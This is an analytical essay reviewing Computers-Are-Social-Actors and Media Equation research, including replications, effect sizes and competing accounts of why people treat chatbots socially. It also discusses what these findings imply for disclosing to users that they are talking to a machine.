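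Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people apply gender stereotypes to a computer that speaks. The 40 participants heard computers with male or female voices. The researchers removed all other gender cues and did not mislead participants about where the voices came from. All three stereotypes they tested for appeared. Participants took praise more seriously from a male voice, judged a female-voiced computer less friendly than a male-voiced one when it evaluated others, and thought a female voice a better teacher of love and relationships but a worse teacher of technical subjects. Jones and Zellou's later variation on this study, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, used an app and commercial synthetic voices and found an effect of accent but not of gender.

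The stereotypes are useful evidence because it is hard to see what sensible purpose they could serve. A person might have reason to listen to a computer when the two are evaluated together, but a user can't judge how well a machine teaches from the voice a programmer chose for it. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) found a similar result using only text. They used a few cues to give computers a dominant or submissive manner, and the 48 participants preferred the computer whose manner resembled their own.

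Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to a computer by measuring how much they would do for it. They gave 76 people two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for them and returned either very useful or mediocre information. In the second, they could help a computer build a colour palette to match human perception by comparing colours on its screen, and they could stop whenever they liked. Half did the second task on the same computer as the first, and half on an identical one.

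Among the people who had received useful information, those who stayed at the same computer made an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved made 5.9. Those who stayed also worked for longer, 104 seconds against 60, and got more comparisons right, 4.47 against 3.19. Fogg and Nass conclude from the number of correct comparisons that their work was of higher quality. This is doubtful, because if those counts refer to all the comparisons, the people who stayed were less accurate, at 41% against 54%.

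After mediocre help the pattern reversed, and people who stayed at the same computer made more mistakes than those who moved. Fogg and Nass call this retaliation. But those who stayed were also in a worse mood, so they may have been careless out of annoyance without meaning to punish the computer. The extra comparisons after good help are more impressive, because they took time and did nothing for the people who made them. Fogg and Nass found that those people were happier, though, so good mood may explain some of that effect too.

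### Habit, old brains and denial

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people who deny that a computer deserves politeness are still polite to it out of habit. They take the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who studied how people rely on familiar categories and overlook details that should make them act differently.

On this explanation, the computer in the politeness experiment gives social cues because it uses words, responds to what the student does and fills the role of a teacher. Until recently, only people did these things. The student has practised not criticising people to their face since childhood, and the cues trigger this routine. The student follows it without asking whether it makes sense for a computer. When the researcher brings it up afterwards, the student thinks about it for the first time and says, perhaps quite sincerely,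 that being polite to a computer would be silly.

Nass and Moon call politeness and reciprocity "overlearned" because people have practised them so often that they no longer need to think about them. But they apply the same explanation to responses that aren't social. In one study they review, people thought that a television set presented as a specialist offered better content than a generalist set. The viewers accepted that specialists are better without asking how that could apply to a television. This mistake doesn't require attributing a mind to the television. If the same process produced the polite ratings, those ratings are not evidence that the students attributed a mind to the computer.

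The Stanford researchers did not always describe their findings this way. Nass (1992) wrote in *Computers Are Social Actors*, the summary of a talk, that people who were sophisticated about computers "exhibit anthropomorphism". Four years later Reeves and Nass defined anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human, and wrote that it was rare and not the basis of the Media Equation. Nass and Moon also reject it as an explanation. So the researchers who produced the best-known evidence that people treat computers socially came to deny that people do so because of a belief about the computer. They were not entirely consistent, because Reeves and Nass also write that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". Perhaps they meant a fleeting acceptance that people drop as soon as they think about it.

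The book also puts more weight on evolution than on habit. Reeves and Nass argue that for nearly all of the 200,000 years of human existence, anything that behaved socially really was a person. Human brains therefore accept whatever seems to be a person, they say, and have not had time to adapt to media. Heyselaar points out that an evolved response should be much the same now as it was in 1994, whereas people can unlearn a habit. Her failure to find any politeness towards a desktop computer in 2022 is easier to reconcile with habit.

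The claim that people were unaware of being polite depends on what they told the researchers, and they might have denied it for other reasons. A student who had gone easy on a computer, for example, might not want to admit this to a researcher who had just made it sound foolish. The comparison between the two computers does not depend on the students' accounts of their motives. It is good evidence that they answered differently, but much weaker evidence of what they were thinking.

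### The programmer behind the computer

A participant could also reasonably have been polite to the computer out of regard for its programmers, who do have feelings. Reeves and Nass report that some people responded to their findings by saying they would be polite to a computer for this reason.

Reeves and Nass have two replies. When they asked participants whether they had thought about the programmer while rating the computer, none said yes. This evidence is weak by their own account, since they argue throughout the book that people cannot reliably report why they respond to media as they do. They also reject the idea that participants were playing make-believe on the same sort of evidence, that nobody said they were.

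Their better reply is that the people who used two computers all assumed that one programmer was responsible for both. If they had wanted to spare the programmer's feelings, they would have had the same reason to be kind on both computers, but they were less kind on the second.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, directly tested whether people who use a computer are addressing its programmer. They gave everyone the same interaction with a computer, but told some participants that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people were already addressing the programmer, telling them so should have made no difference, but the two groups responded differently. A second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again found differences.

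These results count against the view that people treat a computer as a channel for its programmer, but they do not show that people think the computer has a mind. A person can respond differently to a computer and a programmer because they think only the programmer has a mind. Sundar and Nass describe the computer as an "independent source of information", but people can treat something as a source without thinking it understands the information it gives, as they do with a thermometer.

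### What participants knew

In a paper on the companion chatbot Replika, Monti and colleagues (2026) take Media Equation theory to mean that people attribute "agency-like features" to technology while "being fully aware" that it is a machine. Nobody in the politeness experiment thought that a person was typing the facts about American teenagers, yet some of them rated the computer more kindly when they gave the rating on that same computer. If the finding is sound, knowing that something is a machine is not enough to prevent social behaviour towards it, so a label at the top of a chat should not be expected to stop users from being polite to a chatbot.

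"Fully aware" fits less well with Nass and Moon's account, in which people behave socially because they are not thinking about what they know. Their theory is closer to the view that users forget what they are dealing with than to the view that knowledge makes no difference. Reeves and Nass accept that people can "perhaps think their way out" of the automatic response. They compare this to a viewer of a frightening film who repeats that it's only a movie, which helps but makes the plot hard to follow. They expect such efforts to be tiring and short-lived. They also write that the automatic response prevails "absent a significant warning that we've been fooled", which leaves open what would happen with such a warning. The politeness experiments did not include one.

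The experiments also did not compare people who knew they were dealing with a computer with people who did not. Everyone in the basic design knew, and only the computer that asked the questions differed. Suppose a third group had believed a human tutor was sending them the facts, and politeness had raised their ratings by 2.2 points, twice the effect found with the computer. Knowing that the tutor was a machine would then have halved the politeness effect, but the original experiment could not have detected this.

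In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz also compared how people behaved in text conversations when they believed their partner was a computer and when they believed it was a person. They challenge the idea that people treat the two alike. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people did more to manage the impression they made when they believed their interviewer was human. In the Stanford research too, people responded differently when they were told about a shared evaluation in the desert task or about a programmer, although the computer did the same thing in every condition.

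The experiments also measured different outcomes from those at stake in most arguments about disclosure. The Stanford researchers recorded ratings of a session, changes in a ranking, and the number of colours that people compared, which are all social behaviour or judgements about a task. They did not measure whether the computer seemed conscious to people, whether people believed it could feel, or whether they felt understood, as the 31-year-old man said he did after talking to ChatGPT. The closest items on the politeness questionnaire were "friendly" and "warm", but the students used those words to describe a tutoring session, as they might have described a café.

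## Do the Media Equation findings still hold?

The best-known CASA result, that people rate a computer more favorably when they give the rating on that same computer, comes from a study of 20 Stanford students using two computers. In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts but left out the group that answered on paper, because the original researchers had acknowledged that switching from computer to paper could itself change the ratings. Of her 132 participants, 74 rated the computer on the machine they had just used and 58 on an identical machine in the next room. Both groups gave it an average rating of 5.7.

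### How much the replication rules out

The two experiments are easiest to compare with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores.

| Experiment | Same computer | Other computer | *d* | 95% interval for *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 20 students | 5.6 | 4.5 | about 1.6 | about 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Radboud, 132 students | 5.7 | 5.7 | −0.03 | about −0.37 to 0.31 |

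The Stanford group reported a *t* of 3.5, which is the difference divided by its standard error. With ten people in each group, *d* is 3.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 1.6. At that size, the average student answering on the same computer would rate it more kindly than about 95% of the students answering on a different one. In the replication, the standard error of *d* is about √(1/74 + 1/58), or 0.18. The interval in the table extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *d*.

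The replication therefore rules out an effect even a quarter as large as the original among students like these. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, unless the original figure was inflated because small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking.

A small effect could still exist. Heyselaar chose her sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5. If the true value were 0.2, her experiment would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting it, and a reliable test would need nearly 800 people. It is safer to read her conclusion of "no CASA effect" as meaning that any politeness towards a desktop computer is now too weak to matter much.

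The averages are also a little odd, because both groups resembled Stanford's polite students. If students had simply stopped being polite, both groups should have been as frank as the Stanford students on the other computer, who gave it 4.5. The spread of their answers, 2.2 and 2.1, was also closer to the 2.0 of Stanford's polite students than to the 2.5 of the frank ones. This is weak evidence, since Dutch students in 2022 may just have enjoyed the session more than Californians did in the 1990s. But it fits an alternative that Heyselaar herself raises. People now tend to assume that computers share data through the cloud, so the students may not have seen the machine next door as a separate party and may have been polite to both. One way to test this would be to tell half of the students that the second machine was offline.

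She also acknowledges that she could not get the model of computer used in the 1990s, and that she tested only politeness. The findings on flattery, shared evaluation and returned favours still need their own replications.

### Was it only novelty?

Heyselaar favors the explanation that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. The Stanford students had used computers mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them, marked their answers and displayed praise for its own performance would have been unusual. If this explanation is right, people respond socially to chatbots and robots now but will stop, perhaps within a generation.

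Some studies do show responses fading. Heyselaar cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people talked repeatedly to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and with each conversation they reported liking it less and feeling less intimacy with it. Heyselaar also sorts earlier CASA studies by the age of the technology. The successes include studies of a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, while the failures include studies of a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021.

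This sorting is hard to defend in detail. Heyselaar counts a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones among the successes, although smartphones were no longer new by then. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* (Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, 2002) presents the opposite problem. Its 25 participants did seven tasks on a handheld organiser or an early smartphone. None had used an organiser before, so novelty should have made them more generous when the device was present, but they listed fewer likes and more dislikes. Their performance on the tasks seemed to explain their attitudes better than the device's presence did. The study was small, and the researchers wanted it repeated before anyone drew firm conclusions.

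A recent pair of experiments with robots, which Heyselaar co-authored, also fits her account poorly. Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *One size fits all?*, lent a small toy-like robot called Cozmo to 32 people who had never interacted with a social robot. They kept it at home for three days and played with it for at least 20 minutes a day. On the first and last days, they did a task that measures everyday consideration. A participant chooses one of three pens, say two blue and one black, knowing that someone else will choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the next person a choice of colours.

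On both days, participants were no more considerate when Cozmo was going to choose next than when nobody was. But over the same three days, they came to see Cozmo as more humanlike. If novelty were the explanation, they would have behaved socially at the start and less so later, which did not happen. Their perception of Cozmo changed without a matching change in behaviour, which is a reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

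The use of pens may partly explain the earlier result. In a separate survey, people rated the objects from the original task at 5.76 out of 10 for value to humans and 1.30 for value to robots. People who think a robot has no use for a pen have no reason to leave the robot a choice. Nientimp and colleagues therefore replaced the objects with ones that people thought were about equally useful to both, such as routers and USB keys. This time, 200 participants seemed to make considerate choices, and the size of the effect did not differ reliably between human and robot partners.

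That result also has a weakness. The researchers compared choices among three objects, two of them the same colour, with choices among four objects, two of each colour. A person picking at random would take the doubled colour two-thirds of the time from the set of three, but each colour half the time from the set of four. Some of the apparent consideration may therefore be due to chance. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about null results, including Heyselaar's, because a rule of human behaviour can seem not to apply to a machine when the real problem is that the test makes no sense for a machine.

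Nientimp and colleagues suggest that robots may no longer count as emergent technology, since some care homes use them, but their own participants had never encountered one. The novelty account is unclear about whether a technology must be new to the user or to society, so researchers can make almost any result fit it.

### Computers compared with people

Whether people still respond socially to computers is a separate question from whether those responses ever equalled their responses to people. Aharoni and Fridlund noted that many studies in this tradition had no human comparison, and that most of those with one found considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers than towards people.

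In one of the clearest comparisons, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had 130 students do a version of the desert survival task by text. Some believed their partner was a computer program and others believed it was the student next door, but all received replies from the same script. Students who believed their partner was human wrote longer comments, averaging 34.9 words compared with 27.9. They also made more statements that dealt with the relationship itself, such as compliments, personal disclosures, commands and sarcasm, averaging 11.9 over twelve exchanges compared with 2.8.

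The script had a deferential and a domineering version. Assertive students responded to the domineering version with annoyance and sarcasm when they thought a person had written it, but stayed calm when they thought a program had.

So people's beliefs about their partner changed their behaviour about fourfold, although nothing on the screen was different. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the Media Equation. But it doesn't show that people treat computers as mere tools, because the figure for those who believed their partner was a computer was still 2.8, not zero. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that the remainder could come from habit, playing along, or the difficulty of using ordinary language without sounding as if you are addressing somebody. Their coding may also have picked up some plain talk about the task, since "Should be rated higher" counted as giving advice.

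A much larger body of evidence is more mixed. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared a human partner with an artificial one, such as a chatbot, virtual human or robot, that performed the task equally well.

People were less generous towards artificial partners than human ones, for example sharing less money in economic games, and felt less guilt towards them. They saw artificial partners as having less agency and held them less responsible for outcomes. They also found them less likeable and competent, while the difference in social presence was smaller than these. But Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people disclosed about themselves, how much they relied on their partner, or how they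 rated qualities such as rapport and empathy.

A non-significant difference can mean too little data, so Zhou and colleagues also calculated how strongly the results favoured "no difference" over "some difference". Support for no difference was strong for self-disclosure and substantial for rapport and empathy, but ambiguous for whether people said they trusted their partner. Results for many subjective ratings also varied widely between studies. Artificial partners were clearly less likeable in games and service encounters, for instance, but not reliably so in interactions centred on communication.

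If these averages are right, the Media Equation holds for some responses and not for others. People can confide in a machine and rate its empathy as highly as a person's, yet think it less able to act intentionally and feel less obliged to treat it fairly. Emotional presence and attribution of mind do not seem to vary together.

Research on customers has found similar results. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) analysed 943 results from 327 studies and concluded that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but choose and buy from them as they would from people. Buying a product is weak evidence of how a customer sees the seller, however, and Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, still finds that customers tend to react more negatively to automated agents.

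Studies of politeness *by* machines don't test whether people are polite to machines, though they are sometimes cited in this debate. For example, *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2022) found that people enjoyed and trusted a table-setting robot more when it was programmed to be polite. This doesn't show that they felt any need to be polite in return.

### Scripts for machines

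Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, offer another explanation for the mixed results. They start from Nass and Moon's idea that people follow *scripts*, learned routines for familiar situations such as ordering a beer in a bar. In the 1990s people had scripts for dealing with other people but little practice with machines that talked, so they applied those scripts to machines. Since then they have had decades of practice. Gambino, Fox and Ratan argue that people have developed scripts specifically for machines, and now follow them as mindlessly as they once followed the human ones.

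They also consider a simpler explanation for the failed replications, that participants noticed they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one. The studies did not establish whether participants were acting mindlessly, so either explanation could be true.

On both the script account and the novelty account, people respond differently to a machine once it is familiar. If novelty causes the social responses, they should shrink as chatbots become ordinary, until people treat chatbots much as Heyselaar's students treated the desktop. If people are instead learning scripts, their responses should change and then settle into a stable pattern, which may still be social. For example, people might become blunter with a chatbot than with a colleague but also confide in the chatbot more readily. If someone still said goodbye to a chatbot after a month of daily use, that would count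 against the novelty account but not the script account.

Long-term studies reviewed by Gambino and colleagues show change in both directions. In one, children's social responses to a robot declined over time. In another, people did not at first trust a smartphone assistant or see it as a partner, but came to do so over two months. Fading novelty can explain the decline in the first study but not the growing trust in the second. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated chatbot use, participants were more willing at the end than at the beginning to say that seeking care or friendship from a chatbot is acceptable, and even more willing to accept sharing intimate information with one. These are opinions about what people in general may do, and they may have shifted for reasons other than use, but fading novelty would suggest a shift in the opposite direction.

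Some behaviour also looks specific to machines. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) discusses an older study of conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky. Users insulted it and made sexual remarks much more often, and more aggressively, than people do with each other. The insults also differed from the curses people direct at a tool that won't work. The researchers concluded that people treat talking computers as "something not quite an object and yet not quite human". The bluntness of most messages to Claude, described earlier, could be a milder version of this.

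Even behaviour that looks more social can be a script of this kind. People in conversation tend to pick up each other's sentence structures, and *Who Accommodates Whom?* recounts an earlier finding that they did so more with computers than with people. The researchers explained that speakers adapt more to a partner they think has limited abilities, as they might simplify their sentences for a foreigner. This script could go out of date, because modern chatbots show no sign of needing such help.

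The script account is too flexible, because researchers can label warmth, rudeness or indifference a script after seeing the results. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to work out which scripts exist. Until they do, the account is better at explaining old results than at predicting new ones.

The revised version changes what to expect from disclosure. Nass and Moon held that people overlook the signs that they are dealing with a machine, whereas in the revised version people have registered that it is a machine, and their habits follow from that. If so, labeling a chatbot as a machine should make a large difference to someone who has mistaken it for a person, since the label would switch them to another script, but little difference to someone who already knows.

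### From desktops to chatbots

The third premise of the argument about disclosure was that findings about the computers of the 1990s also hold for today's chatbots. Heyselaar's result weakens this premise, because the most famous finding no longer seems to hold even for desktop computers. But her result doesn't show that people have stopped responding socially to chatbots. The computer in her study kept to the original experiment's deliberately impersonal script, whereas chatbots call themselves "I", answer whatever the user types and often express sympathy.

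*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's null result but still expects CASA to apply to chatbots, both because they are an emerging technology and because their social cues are more advanced than a desktop's. If people respond socially to chatbots because they are new, the responses will fade as people get used to them, but there is no reason to expect that if the cause is fluent language. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accordingly reframes the problem as finding which configurations of a computer "make it a social actor again".

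However, adding social cues does not necessarily make the response much stronger. In two meta-analyses of social robots, Xu et al. (2023) found that social cues had small overall effects on social presence and trust, and that only faces and movement had medium to large effects. A text chatbot has no face and does not move, although it converses far better than those robots did.

The best evidence that chatbots elicit social responses comes from studies of chatbots. Findings from ChatGPT users who felt cared for by something they called a computer program are more informative here than findings from Stanford undergraduates. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from people, but only when the researchers labelled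 the model's replies as human. The model's words were evidently good enough to elicit a social response, but people's beliefs about who wrote them still affected how close they felt.

Another difference is time. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A desktop stayed the same as people got used to it, but a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so after 500 conversations a person is dealing with something meaningfully different from what they met in the first ten.

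Repeating the politeness experiment with a chatbot would help, ideally with a human partner for comparison and a second round some months later. But the design would need to change. In the 1990s, a student could leave the computer that had taught them and criticise it on another one. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a different device is usually logged in to the same account, and may reasonably think they are talking to the same ChatGPT.

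## Treating something socially and believing it has a mind

The second premise of the argument about disclosure is that applying a social rule to a machine involves attributing a mind to it. Even if people gave ChatGPT kinder ratings when ChatGPT itself asked for them, this would not establish that premise. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least five explanations of social behaviour towards machines, which differ on whether people attribute a mind to the machine.

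### Habit without belief

Nass and Moon explained social responses to computers as habit, and *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), a study of trust in language models, still describes them as "both subconscious and automatic". Someone who types "thank you" out of habit is not attributing a mind to the chatbot, just as a diner who answers "you too" to a waiter's "enjoy your meal" does not think the waiter is about to eat.

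The best evidence for this account is that people follow social rules with computers and then sincerely deny that a computer deserves such treatment. In 2012 the communication researchers Kim and Sundar tried to measure people's stated beliefs and their social responses separately, using versions of a health website with and without a human-like character. To measure *mindful* anthropomorphism, they had people rate the site on scales such as "machine-like" to "human-like". To measure *mindless* anthropomorphism, they asked how well words such as "friendly", "sociable" and "likeable" described it. They concluded that people's tendency to treat computers as human is mindless. But people also call a neighbourhood friendly, so the second set of ratings may not measure anthropomorphism.

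Habit best explains short, well-practised behaviour. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) reproduces a message in which a user tells a chatbot "Great work thank you, great length!" before correcting it. People often praise before they criticise, to spare the other person's feelings, and this user may have done so without thinking. It is harder to see how habit could make someone feel understood, or produce the relief that the 31-year-old man felt after confiding in ChatGPT.

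### A quick impression that reflection does not erase

The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word *alief* in 2008 for a reaction that includes feelings and urges to act but falls short of belief. One of her examples is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe the glass will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many tremble when they look down. If people react to chatbots in a similar way, sympathetic replies give them the impression that somebody is there while they still believe that nobody is. Unlike habit, this reaction involves a kind of attribution, though one the user rejects.

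Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, explains why such an impression might be so persistent. Our ancestors lost little by mistaking the wind for a predator but could die by making the opposite mistake, so seeing agents too often helped them survive. Language may be an especially strong sign of an agent. In studies, babies too young to talk often judged whether something was an agent more by its ability to communicate than by its resemblance to familiar agents.

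Reinecke also describes a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. Only one participant described the film in purely geometric terms. The others wrote about shapes that fought, chased each other or wanted to escape. This shows how readily people use the language of minds, but probably none of the participants thought that a triangle had wishes. "The big triangle chased the small one" is also the easiest way to report what happened on the screen.

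Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, looked for both kinds of attribution in the same people. They had 137 Koreans discuss a stressful event with a scripted chatbot called Allen, then rate whether Allen could think and act, and whether it could feel pain and fear. The average rating was 2.9 on a seven-point scale, below the neutral point of 4. Next, the participants read a cartoon in which Allen receives a present it did not want but tells the giver that it likes it. When asked why Allen said this, 83 participants attributed a mental state to Allen, such as not wanting to hurt the giver's feelings. The other 54 gave explanations that did not involve a mental state, such as the algorithm behind the chatbot.

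Lee and Hahn call the first kind of answer *implicit* mind perception. That label is questionable because participants thought about the cartoon before writing their explanations, and the story already had Allen wanting a different present. Someone who mentions the giver's feelings may only be completing the story, as they would if asked why Cinderella ran from the ball.

However, the answers were related to how people responded to sympathy. For some participants, Allen added phrases of understanding and encouragement to its questions. In this group, people who had attributed a mental state to Allen rated its messages 4.5 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 3.2 among those who had not. When Allen only asked questions, the two groups' ratings were almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.6. Sympathy from a chatbot seems to have put off people who saw no mind behind it. But Lee and Hahn did not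 manipulate what participants thought of Allen, so people who dislike chatbots in general may have given both the mechanical explanations and the low ratings.

### Make-believe

In 2023 the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argued that people understand social robots as *depictions* of social agents. A child who talks to Kermit the Frog addresses the character, even though the child can see that he is a cloth puppet and may know that a puppeteer is moving him. Clark and Fischer think that people engage with a robot's character in much the same way, while holding its makers and owners responsible for what it does. This would explain how someone can comfort a robot's character and then put the machine away in a cupboard without being inconsistent.

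The journal published replies alongside the article. In a reply he co-wrote, Kurt Gray, who had also worked on the 2007 survey of agency and experience, objects that people treat something that moves and talks as a real social agent with a mind. According to another, no special theory of depiction is needed, because people attribute traits to robots by the same processes they use with each other. The depiction theory also has difficulty explaining the users who took ELIZA for a human. People can only treat something as a depiction if they recognise it as one, so these users cannot have been playing along.

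Make-believe can also change with practice. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) draws on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann's work on how invisible beings come to feel real. Members of some Christian communities at first experience the voice of God as their own, and only after months of practice as coming from outside. People who cultivate imaginary companions called tulpas also need months before the companion seems to act by itself. These people have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies one side, and Pollak and colleagues suggest that this could make the process much faster, though they do not measure whether it does. If they are right, a user could start by playing and end up believing, without ever deciding to stop playing.

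### A useful way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that tracing a chess computer's circuits is a hopeless way to predict its next move. It is much easier to ask what a player who knows the rules and wants to win would do, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. A user who thinks ChatGPT "wants" more detail or "misunderstood" the question is taking the same stance and may get better results.

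Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it really does have them, in the ordinary sense of the words. Someone who takes this stance toward a machine therefore attributes agency to it but need not attribute experience, because a chess computer is equally predictable whether or not it feels anything when it loses.

The account fits earlier research, reported in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), which found that people are more likely to describe themselves as polite towards more advanced AI systems. They may think that a more capable system will respond to tone as a person would. But the account does little to explain responses that do not help people predict a chatbot, such as saying goodbye to it or feeling guilty after insulting it.

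### Literal belief

Some people mean it literally when they attribute a mind to a chatbot. According to Koplin and Moss (2026), in *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?*, Dawkins was not certain that Claude is conscious, but argued that its abilities are difficult to make sense of without some kind of inner experience. Whether or not he was right, he gave reasons for thinking Claude might be conscious, which someone reacting by reflex or playing a game would not need to do.

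A person can believe that a chatbot has a mind without being foolish. Peters imagines a first-time user who knows little about AI and meets a system that talks like a person. We normally infer that other people are conscious from how they behave, so this user has some reason to infer the same about the chatbot, and may give up the belief after learning more.

Behaviour is better evidence of belief when it takes effort or sacrifice and makes little sense without the belief. Lemoine sought legal representation for LaMDA, which is hard to explain as a habit. Peters also discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot. The man had offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would save the planet, and Peters infers that he believed, at least implicitly, that it was conscious. But he might have thought the chatbot could understand an offer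 and keep a promise, which are capacities of agency, without thinking that it could feel.

Believing that machines have minds cannot be the general explanation for why people treat them socially, because too many people who do so deny, apparently sincerely, that they hold this belief.

### Four hard cases

A driver whose car won't start may swear at it. Telling the driver that it is only a car wouldn't help, because the driver already knows that. Habit and a flash of anger are enough to explain the outburst. If the second premise is about all social behaviour, this case is a counterexample, since people can address something as if it could hear them without believing that it can.

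Chatbots may still be different. Joanne Jang, who works on human–AI relationships at OpenAI, accepts that people have always given human traits to cars and robot vacuum cleaners. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, she thinks ChatGPT differs because it responds, mirroring the user's tone, remembering earlier statements and simulating empathy. Cars can also be given humanlike cues. In an experiment described in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, people who "drove" an autonomous car anthropomorphised and trusted it more when it had a name, Iris, and a recorded human voice.

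A person who cries at a death in a film knows throughout that the actor is pretending. In 1978 the philosopher Kendall Walton described a man who is terrified by green slime in a horror film but doesn't leave the cinema or warn anyone. Walton concluded that the man is not literally afraid of the slime, and that his fear is part of a game of make-believe. Gendler's account would instead treat the fear as a real reaction to a danger the man doesn't believe in. On both accounts, the man has a strong emotion without a false belief, so correcting his beliefs would not remove it.

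Walton's example also suggests that we can test whether users believe a chatbot has a mind by looking at what they do next. A user who says that a chatbot is suffering and then closes the window to have lunch resembles the man in the cinema more than Lemoine, who acted on his claim.

*Please, Thank You, and the Ghost in the Machine* cites an unnamed survey in which 55% of Americans say they are polite to chatbots because "it's the nice thing to do". This reason is about how the speaker wants to behave and does not mention the chatbot's feelings. Another 12% say they want to stay on good terms with future AI rulers, though some may be repeating what Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* calls "a typical running gag".

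Others are polite to get better answers, which sometimes works. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared 22,500 prompts and replies from five models in three languages. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, but the best tone varied with the model and the language, and in Spanish a more assertive style worked better. A "thank you" is therefore poor evidence for any one of the five accounts, since it is compatible with all of them.

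Someone who says of a chatbot, "I know it isn't real, but it cares about me," may not be contradicting themselves. They may mean that it isn't human, and literally believe that a non-human being cares about them. They may be using "cares" figuratively to describe the chatbot's conduct, such as asking how they slept, in which case the statement may be accurate. They may be engaged in make-believe and mean that the character cares. Or they may have a persistent impression that the chatbot cares, although they know it does not.

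Habit and the intentional stance are the least helpful explanations here, because the sentence is about feeling and the speaker has stopped to reflect. Asking whether the chatbot would miss the speaker if they never logged in again could help separate the remaining possibilities. A believer would probably say yes, a person speaking figuratively would find the question irrelevant, and a person with a persistent impression might say no but feel uncomfortable about it.

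### What a survey answer can reveal

Peters's ten attitudes differ in two kinds of commitment. *Practical* commitment is how ready a person is to say that chatbots are conscious. *Epistemic* commitment is how far they treat this as true in their own reasoning and decisions, and how firmly they hold to it despite contrary evidence.

| Attitude behind "ChatGPT is conscious" | What the speaker is doing | Is it a belief? |
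|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | Saying or implying it for gain, as in an advertisement | No |
| Conformist affirmation | Giving the answer that seems expected | No |
| Allegiance affirmation | Showing loyalty to a group | No |
| Imaginative affirmation | Treating it as true in imagination, for enjoyment | No |
| Acceptance | Using it as a premise for action without judging it true | No |
| In-between belief | Sincerely asserting it, while automatic reactions point the other way | Partly |
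| Unbiased belief | Believing it on the evidence and remaining open to correction | Yes |
| Biased belief | Believing it and explaining away evidence against it | Yes |
| Non-bizarre delusion | Clinging to it against overwhelming evidence, at a cost to daily life | Yes |
| Bizarre delusion | Building it into a fantastical scheme, such as a godlike AI | Yes |

The table has no row for plain figurative speech. It is closest to imaginative affirmation, which Peters calls "ironic" because the speaker can believe the opposite at the same time.

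A survey can show how many people choose "conscious" and whether that number differs between groups or changes over time, but not which row a respondent belongs to. This matters for disclosure because people in different rows should respond differently to the same notice. An unbiased believer should revise the belief if the notice contains new evidence, while a biased believer should find a reason to dismiss it. Someone who only wanted to give the expected answer may take the notice as a hint about what to say. Their rating would then fall even though they never believed the chatbot was conscious, and an experimenter could mistake this for a change of mind.

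Political scientists face a similar problem with partisan answers and sometimes pay respondents for correct ones. Researchers cannot do this for questions about chatbot consciousness, because there is no agreed answer. Peters points to indirect measures such as implicit association tests, which record how quickly people pair chatbots with words like "aware" or "insentient". These would reveal associations that respondents do not report, but years of advertisements for "empathetic" companions could create such associations even in people who do not believe chatbots are conscious.

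Researchers' cut-offs also cause confusion. Lee and Hahn counted anyone who averaged above 3 as explicitly perceiving a mind in Allen. Since 4 was the neutral answer, this could have included people who, on balance, mildly disagreed that Allen had one.

### The Garland and anti-Garland tests

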